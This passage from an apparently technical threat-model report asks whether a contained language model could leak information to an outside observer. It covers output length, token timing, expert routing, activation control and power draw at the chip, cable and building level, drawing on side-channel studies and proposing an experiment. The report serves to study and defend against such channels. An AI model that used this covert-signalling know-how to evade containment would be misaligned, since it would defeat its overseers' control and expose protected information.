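| Adding random-length text to each message | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets at random intervals | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

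In a simulation, grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models, and groups of five or more removed most of the risk. But some providers that already grouped tokens were still vulnerable. A classifier scored 99 percent on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which sent about 4.4 tokens per message. Fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. They lowered the score of a classifier that used only timing by almost 8 points for GPT-4.1-nano and made no difference for Mistral Large.

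The researchers told the providers about the problem in June 2025 and collected all their classification results before any fixes. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to streamed responses, and Mistral does something similar. This hides the size of each message but not its arrival time. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its own servers, although a score of 92.9 percent is still high.

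More recent work also finds that traffic still reveals a good deal of information when only partial measures are used. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud LLM Services* (2026), rewording prompts reduced the accuracy of identifying which model was answering from 93.2 to 69.5 percent. The paper recommends disguising the traffic as a whole, because sizes, timing and bursts all carry related clues.

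The timing-only results are the relevant ones for the ministry, because no packets leave the building. Even these overstate what an outside observer could learn, because the classifiers had the arrival time of every piece of the answer, and the number of pieces roughly indicated the answer's length.

Questions about money laundering tend to get similar answers, and a classifier with thousands of examples can learn the traffic patterns those answers produce. Like other side-channel results, these do not show that a model can choose its pattern. *Whisper Leak* did not test whether a model could answer the same question with different patterns depending on something it had read elsewhere.

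### Noise on busy and isolated servers

On a commercial service, most of the noise seems to come from the server. Zhang and colleagues found in *Time Will Tell* that GPT-4o's time per token could more than double, even after they excluded extreme values, while network delay varied by only about 30 percent. They partly corrected for the server's variation by sending their own requests at the same time as the victim's and measuring how fast the service was running. The correction improved their success rate by 6 percentage points on one of the five days they tested.

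Batching is one reason for such swings. If the fixed overhead in Ramani and Tantawi's formula for a decode step is 19 milliseconds and each request adds 1, a request running alone gets a token every 20 milliseconds, and one batched with 20 others gets a token every 40. Decoding 100 tokens can therefore take from 2 to 4 seconds and decoding 150 tokens from 3 to 6, so an observer who does not know the load cannot always tell them apart. To be distinguishable at any load in this range, the intended lengths would have to differ by more than a factor of two. Only two such lengths fit between 100 and 400 tokens, or at best three if the load rarely reaches its extremes.

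An isolated server with few users has much less of this noise. Suppose ten analysts each ask a question every ten minutes, at random moments, and every answer takes 9 seconds. About three quarters of the answers will not overlap with any other. With 200 analysts, only about one in 400 will avoid overlap. Overlapping requests are a bigger problem for someone watching the building than for a network eavesdropper, who can usually see which packets belong to which user.

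Isolation also takes away the observer's best means of calibration, because nobody outside the ministry can query its server. In both Carlini and Nasr's work and *Time Will Tell*, the attackers could send requests to the target services and learn how they behaved. An outsider who knew the ministry's model and hardware could build a copy and time it, but would still have to guess the settings, the length of the prompts and how many analysts were working.

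## What changes the amount of work done for each token

A model that signals through length has to write an answer of a chosen length or vary the length of its hidden reasoning. If it could make some tokens require more work than others, it could change the server's power draw while keeping its answer at the normal length. Speculative decoding already makes some text quicker to produce, but that depends on how the operator sets up the server. The other possible causes of differences between tokens are the model's design and the chip.

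### Dense models

In a dense transformer, the standard design for language models, every token passes through every layer and uses nearly every weight. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with P weights performs about 2P operations per token, regardless of which token it is.

The exception is attention, the part of each layer that relates the newest token to the earlier ones. Its cost grows with the length of the context. If a model has L layers and represents each token by d numbers, a token with c tokens before it needs roughly

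2P + 4Ldc

operations. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The weights account for 16 billion operations per token, and a context of 1,000 tokens adds half a billion, or 3 percent. Attention needs as many operations as everything else only at about 30,000 tokens.

The ministry's documents would make up most of that context. With 10,000 tokens of documents, the last token of a 400-token answer takes about 1 percent more computation than the first. The model can increase the computation for its next token only by writing more, which is the same signal as output length, and it cannot reduce that computation.

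### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the large feed-forward network in most layers with many separate ones, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and picks the K with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs:

y = Σ pₑ fₑ(x), summed over the K chosen experts

Here x is the token's vector, fₑ(x) is the output of expert e, and pₑ is the weight the router gives that expert. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts in which each token uses four.

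In a mixture-of-experts model, the token affects which experts run, but usually not how many. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when the number of experts per token (K) is fixed, every token gets the same amount of expert computation, however hard the token is. The operation count is then as constant as in a dense model.

Routing changes how evenly the work is spread across experts. During prefill, hundreds or thousands of tokens go through the router together, and some experts get more of them than others. If the experts sit on different accelerators, some chips may finish early and wait for the busiest one. Training usually pushes the router towards even loads, but it doesn't make them equal for every prompt.

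Batching also changes the amount of work per token. Suppose each token uses 6 of 64 experts and the server decodes two requests together. The layer fetches the weights of 6 experts if both tokens need the same ones, and of 12 if they have none in common. With a single request, it always fetches 6. A quiet server like the ministry's would therefore show little of this variation, and the model has no information about the other requests in the batch.

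### What routing reveals about the text

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *MoEcho* that an attacker can learn a great deal from knowing which experts run. They mainly studied DeepSeek-V2 Lite, an open model that uses 6 of 64 experts per token in each of 26 layers. During prefill, the software groups the tokens by expert, so an attacker can learn only how many tokens each expert processed. During decode, the attacker can learn exactly which experts processed each token.

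The researchers ran a spy program on the same machine as the model. To track decode on a CPU, the program moved part of every expert out of main memory, waited for the model to produce a token, and then timed how long each part took to load. A fast load meant the model had just used that expert. On a GPU, they applied the same idea to a cache of memory addresses and also used the chip's performance counters to measure each expert's workload during prefill.

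The researchers used the prefill measurements to identify which of 116 illnesses a synthetic health record mentioned, and were right 99.8 percent of the time. From the decode measurements, they recovered 92.8 percent of the answer's tokens on the ordinary processor and 82.5 percent on the graphics processor.

The 99.8 percent figure applies to short prompts that followed a template. For short free-form prompts, the success rate was 56.5 percent even when the researchers recorded the routing directly, compared with less than 1 percent for guessing. The attacker also recovered answers more accurately after training on similar text. With directly recorded routing, accuracy was 92 to 94 percent when the training and test texts came from the same dataset and 68 to 86 percent when they came from different ones.

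The observer outside the ministry has no program on the server, but power readings have exposed expert routing too. Observing the routing doesn't mean that the model can control it separately from its words. Word choice does affect routing. Ding and colleagues found that 333 of the model's 1,664 experts ran at significantly different rates for the tokens "I" and ";", and 87 did for the digits 1 and 2. But an observer who can recover nine tenths of an answer from its routing can already read most of the answer, so a hidden signal in the routing would add little.

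### Models that spend more on some tokens

In a few recent models, the number of operations varies from token to token. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 560 billion parameters and a set of "zero-computation experts", which return their input unchanged. The router picks 12 experts for each token in each layer, but on average only about eight of them do any computation. A token can use from 18.6 to 31.3 billion parameters, so the maximum is 68 percent higher than the minimum.

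Real tokens probably stay well inside that range, because reaching either end would require the same extreme number of working experts in every layer. During training, the number of working experts had a standard deviation of about 3. One more working expert in every layer adds about 1.06 billion parameters, since (31.3 − 18.6)/12 = 1.06. A token with three extra experts in all 28 layers would use 3.2 billion parameters more than the average of 27 billion, an increase of 12 percent. If the layers varied independently, the standard deviation for a whole token would be only about 2 percent. The true variation is probably between these two percentages.

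The number of working experts a token gets depends partly on the kind of text. In the model's first layer, function words, numbers and punctuation get fewer than other tokens. Across benchmarks, English text gets more than Chinese text or mathematics. During training, a control mechanism kept the average close to 27 billion active parameters per token, but only over large batches of text, so a single answer can still be above or below that average.

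Other designs have similar patterns:

- LongCat-Flash-Lite, a smaller relative that *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) introduces, uses 2.9 to 4.5 billion parameters per token.
- In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026), variable names, operators and keywords in program code activate more experts than boilerplate and whitespace.
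- *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) adapts finished models so that they can skip experts. The adapted model does more work on tokens where it is uncertain. This varies within a single answer and doesn't simply follow the difficulty of the task.

A model of this type could influence its own workload through its choice of words. But over a 100-token answer, a 2 percent increase in the average work per token adds only about as much work as two extra tokens. An observer who measures only total energy could not tell that increase from a slightly longer answer, and Qwen3-8B's typical error of 52 tokens would hide a difference this small. An observer who could measure power and duration separately would be better able to distinguish them. Even then, the model would have to choose words for how much computation they require while still answering the question, and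 none of these papers tested that.

### Early exit

Early exit is another way to reduce the computation used on easy tokens. The model estimates its confidence in the next token at an intermediate layer and skips the remaining layers if that confidence is high enough. If a 32-layer model stops at layer 16, it saves roughly half the work for that token.

Later tokens need stored context from every layer, but a token that exits early leaves none in the layers it skipped. The server then has to compute the missing entries or produce worse text. *River-LLM* (2026) calculates that exiting token by token could make a model 3.3 times as fast on school maths problems, with a 6 percent drop in accuracy, but only if filling in the missing context and deciding when to exit took no time.

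Batching makes early exit even harder, because the tokens in a batch may be ready to exit at different layers. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) describes a server that lets each token exit when it is ready. The paper also notes that existing early-exit models, such as LayerSkip, lose a lot of quality when they exit often enough to be useful.

Early exit therefore seems to be mainly a research technique. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) found that newer models gain less from stopping early because they have fewer redundant layers, and that mixture-of-experts models gain less than dense ones. The type of task had only a weak effect on where a model could exit, which suggests that a model would have limited influence over its exits even on a server that allowed them. The ministry can avoid the question by not installing a model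 that supports early exit.

### Why the same operations can draw different power

Even when the number of operations is the same, the power they draw can differ. A chip draws some power all the time and additional power whenever its transistors switch. Engineers usually approximate the second part as

P = αCV²f

where C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, V is the voltage, f is the clock frequency and α is the share of the circuits that switch in a typical clock cycle. The numbers in a calculation affect α. If a multiplier receives the same two numbers twice in a row, few of its transistors switch the second time. If the numbers are unrelated, many do.

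Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured how the values in a matrix affect power draw on an Nvidia A100 accelerator. They multiplied two matrices of 16,384 rows and columns, first with a single value repeated throughout each matrix and then with random values. The chip drew about 239 watts with the repeated values and 398 watts with the random ones, an increase of 67 percent. The multiplication also ran about 4 percent slower with random values. On a 64-core AMD processor, power rose by only 19 percent.

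In the same experiments, power draw depended less on the values themselves than on how much they changed from one step to the next. Processing matrices that were half zeros and half random numbers drew as much power as processing fully random ones when the zeros and random numbers were finely mixed.

*Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, 2024) tested a wider range of input patterns on an A100 and included number formats that language models use. Power varied by up to 38 percent, while running time stayed the same to within microseconds. Sorting the numbers, replacing many of them with zeros, and making their bits more similar each reduced power. The trends were similar on the older V100 and the newer H100.

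The numbers being multiplied can also affect speed. Tao and colleagues noticed this on an Nvidia B300 while comparing two pieces of software, one of which had accidentally used meaningless leftover data as its weights. In a follow-up test, they changed only the weights' values. The grouped multiplication in the table is the kind that mixture-of-experts models use.

| Weight values | Grouped multiplication | Ordinary multiplication |
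|---|---|---|
| Random, from a bell curve | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Random, spread evenly | 31.7 ms | 25.8 ms |
| One value throughout | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

One possible explanation is that frequent transistor switching pushes the chip to its power limit, and the chip then lowers its clock speed. The cause remains uncertain because the researchers did not record power or clock speed during this test, which was a single run with five timed calls per case.

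### Why real text should have a smaller effect

The largest differences in these benchmarks come from comparing random numbers with constants, zeros or sorted lists. A working language model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token, resemble random numbers much more closely, whatever the text. The distribution of random numbers can still matter. Gregersen and colleagues found that the spread of the values made no significant difference to power, but that a larger average could reduce power. The two random rows in the table differ by only 2 and 4 percent. But when Tao and colleagues gave every weight the same size and a random sign, the grouped multiplication took 16 percent less time than with bell-curve values, less than half the saving from all zeros.

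The two power studies also generally changed both matrices at once. In a language model, one matrix contains the weights, which the text cannot alter, so a different sentence can change only the other matrix.

Decode also differs from these benchmarks in that it spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. *FinGraV* (2024) found that large matrix multiplications draw more total chip power than multiplying a matrix by a single vector, which mainly moves data. Decoding a single request is much closer to the second case. Most of the data it moves are weights, which in a dense model are the same for every token.

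Each token goes through hundreds of matrix multiplications, so a pattern that reduces power draw in one layer may increase it in another. If the server is also processing other people's requests, the numbers from those requests pass through the same circuits.

Neither power study ran a language model, so neither shows how much power per token varies with real text. A few percent or less seems a more reasonable guess than 67 percent.

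### Whether a model can control its internal states

This evidence shows that different words or numbers lead to different amounts of work or power, but not that a model can choose the amount. The closest tests of that ability are studies of whether models can change their activations on request without changing their text.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked several Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version, the instruction was not to think about the word. Lindsey then measured how strongly the model represented the word while it wrote the sentence. The measure was the cosine similarity

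cos(h, v) = h·v / (|h| |v|)

between the activations h and a direction v associated with the word. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

On average, every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most models represented it more strongly than unrelated words even when told not to think about it. In Claude Opus 4.1, a promised reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Sentences that only mentioned the word, such as a remark that the writer often thinks about aquariums, had a much weaker effect or none. This suggests the models were responding to the instruction as well as to the word.

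In Opus 4.1, the extra representation had disappeared by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the text, as a hidden signal would require. But its strength varied greatly between words and sentences, and often rose sharply on a few tokens with no obvious pattern. The difference between the two instructions was also generally larger in older and less capable models, so these results give no sign that this kind of control improves as models get better.

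In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten open models could shift a score based on their activations in a requested direction while the text was fixed. Only three could, by at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

### From a concept to a power level

Even if a model can represent aquariums more strongly when instructed to, it may not be able to raise its power draw by 5 watts. In a dense model, the instruction changes the values of some activations but not the number of operations. The new values may cause more, fewer or about the same number of transistors to switch. The result could also depend on the chip, the number format and the order in which the software performs the multiplications, so the same thought might raise power draw on one server and lower it on another.

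The model would also need to have learned which of its computations produce which power levels. Ordinary training includes neither power readings nor a reward for changing them, so it gives the model no reason to learn this. Someone could train a model to do it, but they would need hardware like the ministry's, and the effect would still have to be large enough to learn from.

The gap is narrower for a model like LongCat-Flash, whose router uses the same internal activations to set how many working experts each token gets. A change in what the model represents could therefore change the number of operations, even if the text stayed the same. It is an open question whether the difference would be large enough to be useful.

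An experiment could test this directly. Researchers would run a model alone on one accelerator at a fixed clock speed and make it write the same sentence every time. They would supply the sentence one token at a time, since supplying it all at once would turn the work into prefill. They would prompt the model to think about one of two words, using prompts with the same number of tokens, and measure the average power over each sentence. Control prompts that only mention the words, like Lindsey's, would show whether any difference in power comes from the instruction or just from the different context.

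The number of runs depends on the noise. If the power of a run varies with a standard deviation of σ and the researchers want to detect a difference of δ, the usual formula gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (σ/δ)²

runs for each instruction, for an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference at the 5 percent significance level. To detect half a watt against 5 watts of noise, they would need about 1,600 runs per instruction. At 20 milliseconds per token and 100 tokens per sentence, that is just under an hour of decoding for each.

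A difference between the two words would still show only dependence, not control. To test control, the researchers could tell the model to raise or lower its power and show it the reading after each sentence. Baldelli and colleagues used this method with activation scores, and in comparison sessions they gave the model random scores. The same comparison would separate a response to real power readings from drift as the conversation gets longer. Because the ministry's model has no meter, the researchers would then have to remove the readings and check whether the model being tested could still produce the requested power level. They would need to repeat the test on a dense model, a model with a fixed number of experts and one like LongCat-Flash, because a result for one design may not hold for the others.

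## What power meters and shared hardware reveal about inference

A longer answer keeps the accelerator busy longer, and some models do more work on some tokens than on others. What an observer can learn from this depends heavily on where they measure. Researchers have observed AI hardware through another program on the same machine, a probe beside the chip, a sensor on the chip's supply cable and, mostly in simulation, the building's power feed.

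The outsider in the ministry's case can reach only the building's power feed. A program on the server would also be behind the one-way link, so it would need its own way to send out its readings. Measurements taken closer to the chip still matter, because a signal too weak to detect there is unlikely to be detectable at the building's power feed.

### Power readings from another account

Nvidia's accelerators report their power draw, temperature and load to software, and an ordinary user account can often read these measurements. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could reveal something about private text that a model had read earlier.

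The models studied have a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that summarises the conversation so far. Several recent models save memory by using a recurrent state in some of their layers instead of storing context for every token. Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, the model in the power experiment, is also a mixture-of-experts model that uses six experts per token in each of 40 layers.

The private text consisted of comments by invented authors of known age. For each author, the researchers loaded the recurrent state that the comments had produced and had the model process the same eight public tokens. The server ran the author's session in a batch with 15 copies of a public reference session. Whenever the author's session selected an expert that the reference copies had not, the accelerator did extra work. In a preliminary test with 32 authors, this added 11 to 24 percent to the number of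 expert computations, and the batch took correspondingly longer.

Meanwhile, a separate account without special privileges read the power draw of the whole A100 accelerator every 20 milliseconds. It had no access to the comments or to the model's answers and internal numbers. Partitioning lets several users share one accelerator. The model ran in its own partition, but the power reading covered all of them.

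The observer used the power readings to time each run, noting when power fell from its active level to its idle level. It then compared this time with that of a control run in which all 16 sessions were reference copies. In the preliminary test, the difference over 32 repetitions averaged 1.1 seconds, or about 34 milliseconds per repetition. The repetition was essential because 34 milliseconds is less than two power readings.

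The researchers compared each author with four reference sessions and used the results to estimate the author's age. The table gives the mean error in years for 60 authors not used to build the predictor.

| Basis for the estimate | Only the recurrent state is private | The whole session is private |
|---|---|---|
| Median age of the training authors | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Power during control runs | 11.3 | 11.0 |
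| Power during real runs | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Expert choices recorded by software | 7.6 | 8.3 |

In the first experiment, everything in the stored context except the recurrent state was public, so the improvement must have come from that state. The power readings did almost as well as direct records of which experts the model used. Measuring one author took 320 seconds. With 60 authors, the 95 percent interval for the improvement over guessing the median runs from 2.0 to 5.0 years.

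The second experiment was closer to a real attack, because a single account both sent the public requests and read the power draw. The result was weaker, with an error of 9.6 years. The account also needed the server's permission to add text to the private sessions, although it never saw their contents.

These experiments give unusually direct evidence that something a model has read can change its workload without changing the text it writes. But the extra work arose only because the author's session shared a batch with reference sessions, so it would not occur on a server that handled one request at a time. The researchers also restored the same state before each repetition, whereas the ministry's model normally answers a question only once.

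Fu and colleagues also point out that the model did not encode anyone's age or any other message, and processed the public tokens as usual. The link between age and timing came from a predictor they had trained on writers whose ages were known. The result supports the premise that the workload varies with what the model has read, but leaves open whether a model could choose the variation.

### Programs that time shared memory

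A spy program can learn about another program without power readings if the two share memory hardware. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, discussed earlier, reports how well such a program can estimate output length. When the researchers fixed the lengths, the order of the estimates closely matched the order of the true lengths, with a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.998 across five models. When the model could stop on its own, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

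These figures exclude runs in which the spy could not tell where one request ended and the next began. For the three larger models, it separated the requests in six of nine runs. Requests a second or less apart merged into one.

The attack also needs a particular kind of server; the vulnerable models kept part of their weights in the machine's main memory, which caused a steady stream of data between the accelerator and that memory. When the researchers tried a vLLM server that moved only stored context to main memory, in short bursts, their detector did no better than guessing, even with 48 requests in progress. The volume of traffic alone does not determine whether a server leaks. With artificial traffic, the researchers found no leak below an average of about 2 gigabytes per second written to main memory, but they could detect when two small language models were generating text, even though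 the traffic was only 0.5 to 1 gigabyte per second. If the ministry's model fits entirely on its accelerators, this attack probably reveals little.

In the covert version, a cooperating program sent 512 bits at 20 bits per second without an error. At 100 bits per second, about 9 percent of the bits were wrong.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports a different way for information to leak between users of Nvidia's GH200, a module that combines an ordinary processor with an accelerator. When the accelerator uses data in main memory often enough, the system moves that data into the accelerator's own memory. Other users' activity can delay these moves, even when each user has a separate partition. A spy program can therefore monitor that activity by repeatedly timing the moves of its own data.

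From about 16,000 measurements per second, the researchers estimated the total number of tokens in Gemma 3 1B's prompt and answer with a mean error of 4.6 tokens. Without help, Qwen3-8B missed its target length by 52 tokens, so an observer this precise could measure length far more accurately than such a model can control it.

However, the test used 20 prompts, one small model and one request at a time. The spy also relied on a burst of activity when the model's program shut down. A server that stays running between requests, as the ministry's presumably would, may not produce that burst.

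Researchers used the same kind of measurement to identify which of 20 language models was running, with up to 94 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 72 percent when they trained the classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's. Calibrating on a copy of a server that one cannot reach may therefore give less accurate results.

Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider the leak a security issue, because the information is coarse and untrusted users do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attack does not require users to share that connection. An error of 4.6 tokens is small for an estimate of output length, but only a test on a busy, continuously running server would show how precise the attack is under those conditions.

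### A probe beside the chip

A physical probe records the small electromagnetic fields that switching transistors produce. Using one requires no account on the machine, but someone has to place it within a few centimetres of the processor. In *CSI NN* (2019), the origin of much of the later work, Batina and colleagues used electromagnetic and power measurements to work out the architecture of a neural network running on a small microcontroller.

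In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues used the technique to read a language model's output. They ran Llama-3.2-1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card, and held a magnetic probe against the underside of its circuit board, taking about 500 million samples per second. They focused on the last stage of each decode step, when the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.

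A classifier picked the right word out of 50 related to health and privacy 97.2 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing. The researchers recorded each word 2,415 times to train and test the classifier, but 250 training recordings per word were enough for 89 percent accuracy.

Words outside the training set were much harder to identify. A second method ranked all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary and placed the correct one in the top 100 in 67 percent of cases, but almost never in the top five. The researchers also reconstructed prompts from the recordings and recovered the key word in 88.7 percent of 1,024 cases, though these prompts all asked the model to repeat "hello" and one other word.

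The test conditions favoured the observer because the researchers fixed the processor's clock speed and used an electrical signal from the computer to mark the part of each recording they needed. They did not test a GPU, which runs many more operations in parallel and at higher clock speeds, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a data-centre accelerator.

The same experiment's recording of a short answer is more relevant to output length. It shows one long block of activity for prefill and then a separate block for each token, so an observer at this distance could count the tokens. A covert signal would add little if the observer can also read the words, although a model could still use it to pass on something that its answer left out.

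The probe results don't establish whether the leak comes from the numbers in the calculation or from small differences in when each operation runs. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues separated the two by running one operation from Qwen3.5-2B, in which the model reads part of its recurrent state, on a programmable chip with a fixed sequence of steps. They also fixed all the other inputs, so only the numbers in the state differed from person to person.

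By sampling the chip's power 40 million times per second, researchers correctly identified which of four private facts the model had stored for a person in 49 of 64 cases. Guessing would be right in about 16. The differences here came from text that a model had read, whereas the earlier benchmarks compared artificial patterns such as zeros and random numbers.

The chip ran at 10 megahertz, more than a hundred times slower than a data-centre accelerator, and performed only this operation. The researchers repeated each calculation many times and averaged the recordings. An accelerator runs thousands of such calculations at once, and its total power draw includes all of them.

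### A sensor on the supply cable

Clamping a sensor around an accelerator's power cable requires access to the inside of the server or rack, but not to its software. Much of the recent work that assumes this level of access is intended to help verify international agreements on AI. An inspector would use the sensor to check that an operator who has declared only inference is not secretly training a model.

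*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200 at about 200,000 samples per second. A detector was trained on recordings of permitted work (prefill, decode and an idle chip) and flagged any five-second window of current that looked different.

The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of decode windows and 0.1 percent of idle ones. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

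Distinguishing training from inference is a much coarser task than reading differences within inference. Training and decode load the chip differently, and the detector treats all decode as one category. At 20 milliseconds per token, a five-second window covers 250 tokens. The detector should ignore any difference between two answers, so its success doesn't show how visible such differences are.

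When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged every prefill window. Prefill and decode evidently look different when measured at the supply cable, which could help an observer tell when decode begins.

Calibration was a problem here as well. Decode looked stable over five days when the detector had learned from several recording sessions. But when Kimpson used only about four minutes of one recording as the reference in a side test, the detector flagged 29 percent of decode windows from other days, compared with 11 percent from the rest of the same recording.

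A classifier developed in one laboratory also made errors on recordings from another. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a similar probe at about 10 million samples per second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on types of model absent from its training data. But when Kimpson tried two versions of it on the H200 recordings, one labelled all of the prefill as training. The other labelled only 2.4 percent of the prefill as training, but missed training that shared the chip with inference.

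Kimpson's test also used a small model, with 168 million parameters, on a single accelerator. An outsider would face a much larger model and would have no record of the server's normal behaviour.

### How power follows individual requests

*From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) measured the power drawn by inference in more detail, to help engineers plan data centres. Telemetry recorded the power draw of A100 and H100 accelerators four times per second while the servers handled requests at different rates. Prefill typically takes an accelerator to 80 or 90 percent of its rated maximum power, and decode takes it to between 40 and 60 percent.

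On a lightly loaded server, power readings follow individual requests. With an average of one request every four seconds, power rose sharply when a request arrived, stayed level during decode and fell when the answer was complete. Someone with a cable sensor that measured power this cleanly could time decode separately from queueing and prefill, which is not possible from total response time alone.

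At four readings per second, the observer could misjudge the start and the end of decode by up to a quarter of a second each. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, each has a standard deviation of 0.25/√12, or 0.07 seconds. Their combined standard deviation is about 0.1 seconds, or five tokens at 20 milliseconds per token.

That is very little next to the 65-token scatter estimated for Qwen3-8B. Independent errors combine as

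√(65² + 5²) ≈ 65

so the observer would know the intended length almost as well as if they had counted the tokens. On a quiet server with a known speed, the main limit would be the model's control over its length, not the meter. The observer would also see the decode steps that the model spends on hidden reasoning, but could not tell them apart from those of the visible answer.

It is harder to tell from power draw when a particular answer ends if requests overlap. Wilkins and colleagues found that power rises with the number of active requests, but only up to a point that depends on the hardware. Near that point, total power may barely change when one answer ends. Even a visible drop in power doesn't identify which request ended.

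The measurements also suggest that expert routing affects power on real servers. Wilkins and colleagues built a model that predicts power from the number of active requests. Its typical error in total energy was below 5 percent for ordinary dense models and about 11 percent for two mixture-of-experts models, for which it also missed much of the change in power over time. They attribute the worse predictions to routing, which their model did not include. They did not test how much of the variation came from the text itself.

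### What reaches the building's power feed

An outsider who can measure only the building's power supply sees the total for everything inside, so in a large data centre other servers would hide most of the detail. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a site with 240 servers, using their power measurements and a day of requests to a Microsoft service. The standard deviation of power, as a share of its average, was 0.583 for one server and 0.127 for the whole site.

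If N servers vary independently, their average total power grows in proportion to N, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √N. The relative variation is then

relative variation of the site = relative variation of one server / √N

For 240 servers, this gives 0.583/15.5, or about 0.04. The simulated figure is higher, probably because all the servers follow the same daily rise and fall in demand. That slow pattern would not hide an answer lasting a few seconds, since an observer could subtract it. The combined fluctuations of the other servers, about 15 times as large as those of one server, are a bigger obstacle.

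Repeating a signal helps an observer average out this noise, but halving the noise takes four times as many repetitions. To see one server among 240 as clearly as one server alone, the observer would need roughly 240 times as many.

If decode raises a server's power draw by 300 watts, one answer would add about 0.05 percent to the simulated site's average draw of 630,000 watts. If the ministry has only one server, no other servers would mask the increase, but lifts, lights, air conditioning and anything else on the same supply would still add noise. The inference-power studies did not measure how well one answer would stand out against that noise.

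The equipment between the accelerator and the meter can also smooth the signal. Power supplies store some energy, and a building may have backup batteries for its servers. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated several forms of smoothing. They note that a large enough energy store could flatten the load completely, but they did not simulate one.

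The meter itself averages power over some period. If that period is τ seconds, a regular fluctuation with frequency f shrinks by the factor

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

If power rises and falls with each decode step, 50 times per second, a meter that averages over a quarter of a second preserves less than 3 percent of that fluctuation. The same meter preserves more than 99 percent of the fluctuation when power rises for eight seconds and then falls for eight seconds. Moderate smoothing therefore removes differences between tokens long before it hides the length of an answer.

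A meter that reports only 15-minute averages reveals far less than one that reports more often. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 400-token answer takes six seconds longer to decode than a 100-token answer. At 300 watts, those six seconds use an extra 1,800 joules, which raises the 15-minute average by two watts. One extra question from an analyst could raise it by a similar amount.

### Why training is easier to see than inference

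The same simulation was built to detect training, which produces a much more recognisable signal in the building's power feed. When many accelerators train one model, they alternate between heavy computation and a quieter phase in which they exchange results. They do this in step, about once per second, so the fluctuations in their power draw add up instead of averaging out.

With a meter that took at least two readings per second, the detector found at least 96 percent of simulated training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. It falsely reported training in 1 percent of cases. Averaging over a full second could remove most of the signal, because the high and low phases of each cycle cancel out.

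Inference does not produce repeated power fluctuations like those of training, because requests keep joining and leaving the batch. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also makes this distinction between inference and training.

In the simulation, the detector looks for training against a background of inference. Kimpson and colleagues represented decode as random variation over a range of frequencies. They chose its strength themselves and deliberately set it high to give the detector a difficult test. Their results therefore cannot show how visible a particular answer would be on a real supply, or whether a meter could distinguish a long answer from a short one.

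### What PowerHammer demonstrated

A deliberate signal can travel further than these accidental ones. In *PowerHammer* (2018), Guri and colleagues sent data out of a computer by varying its power consumption. A receiver on the computer's own power cable picked up 1,000 bits per second, and one at the electrical panel for the whole floor picked up 10.

The experiment shows that a sensor at a shared electrical panel can pick up a signal from a computer. The sensor's position greatly affects the rate, which was 100 times lower at the panel than at the cable.

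The sender was a program that controlled the activity of the computer's processor cores, so it could switch them between heavy work and idling. A language model cannot do this. At 1,000 bits per second, each bit takes one millisecond on average. A server that produces a token every 20 milliseconds completes only a twentieth of a decode step in that time.

At 10 bits per second, each bit takes 100 milliseconds, or five decode steps. A model that signals through output length controls only when decoding ends, which happens once per answer. The rates in PowerHammer are therefore not estimates of how fast a language model could send data, even at the same electrical panel.

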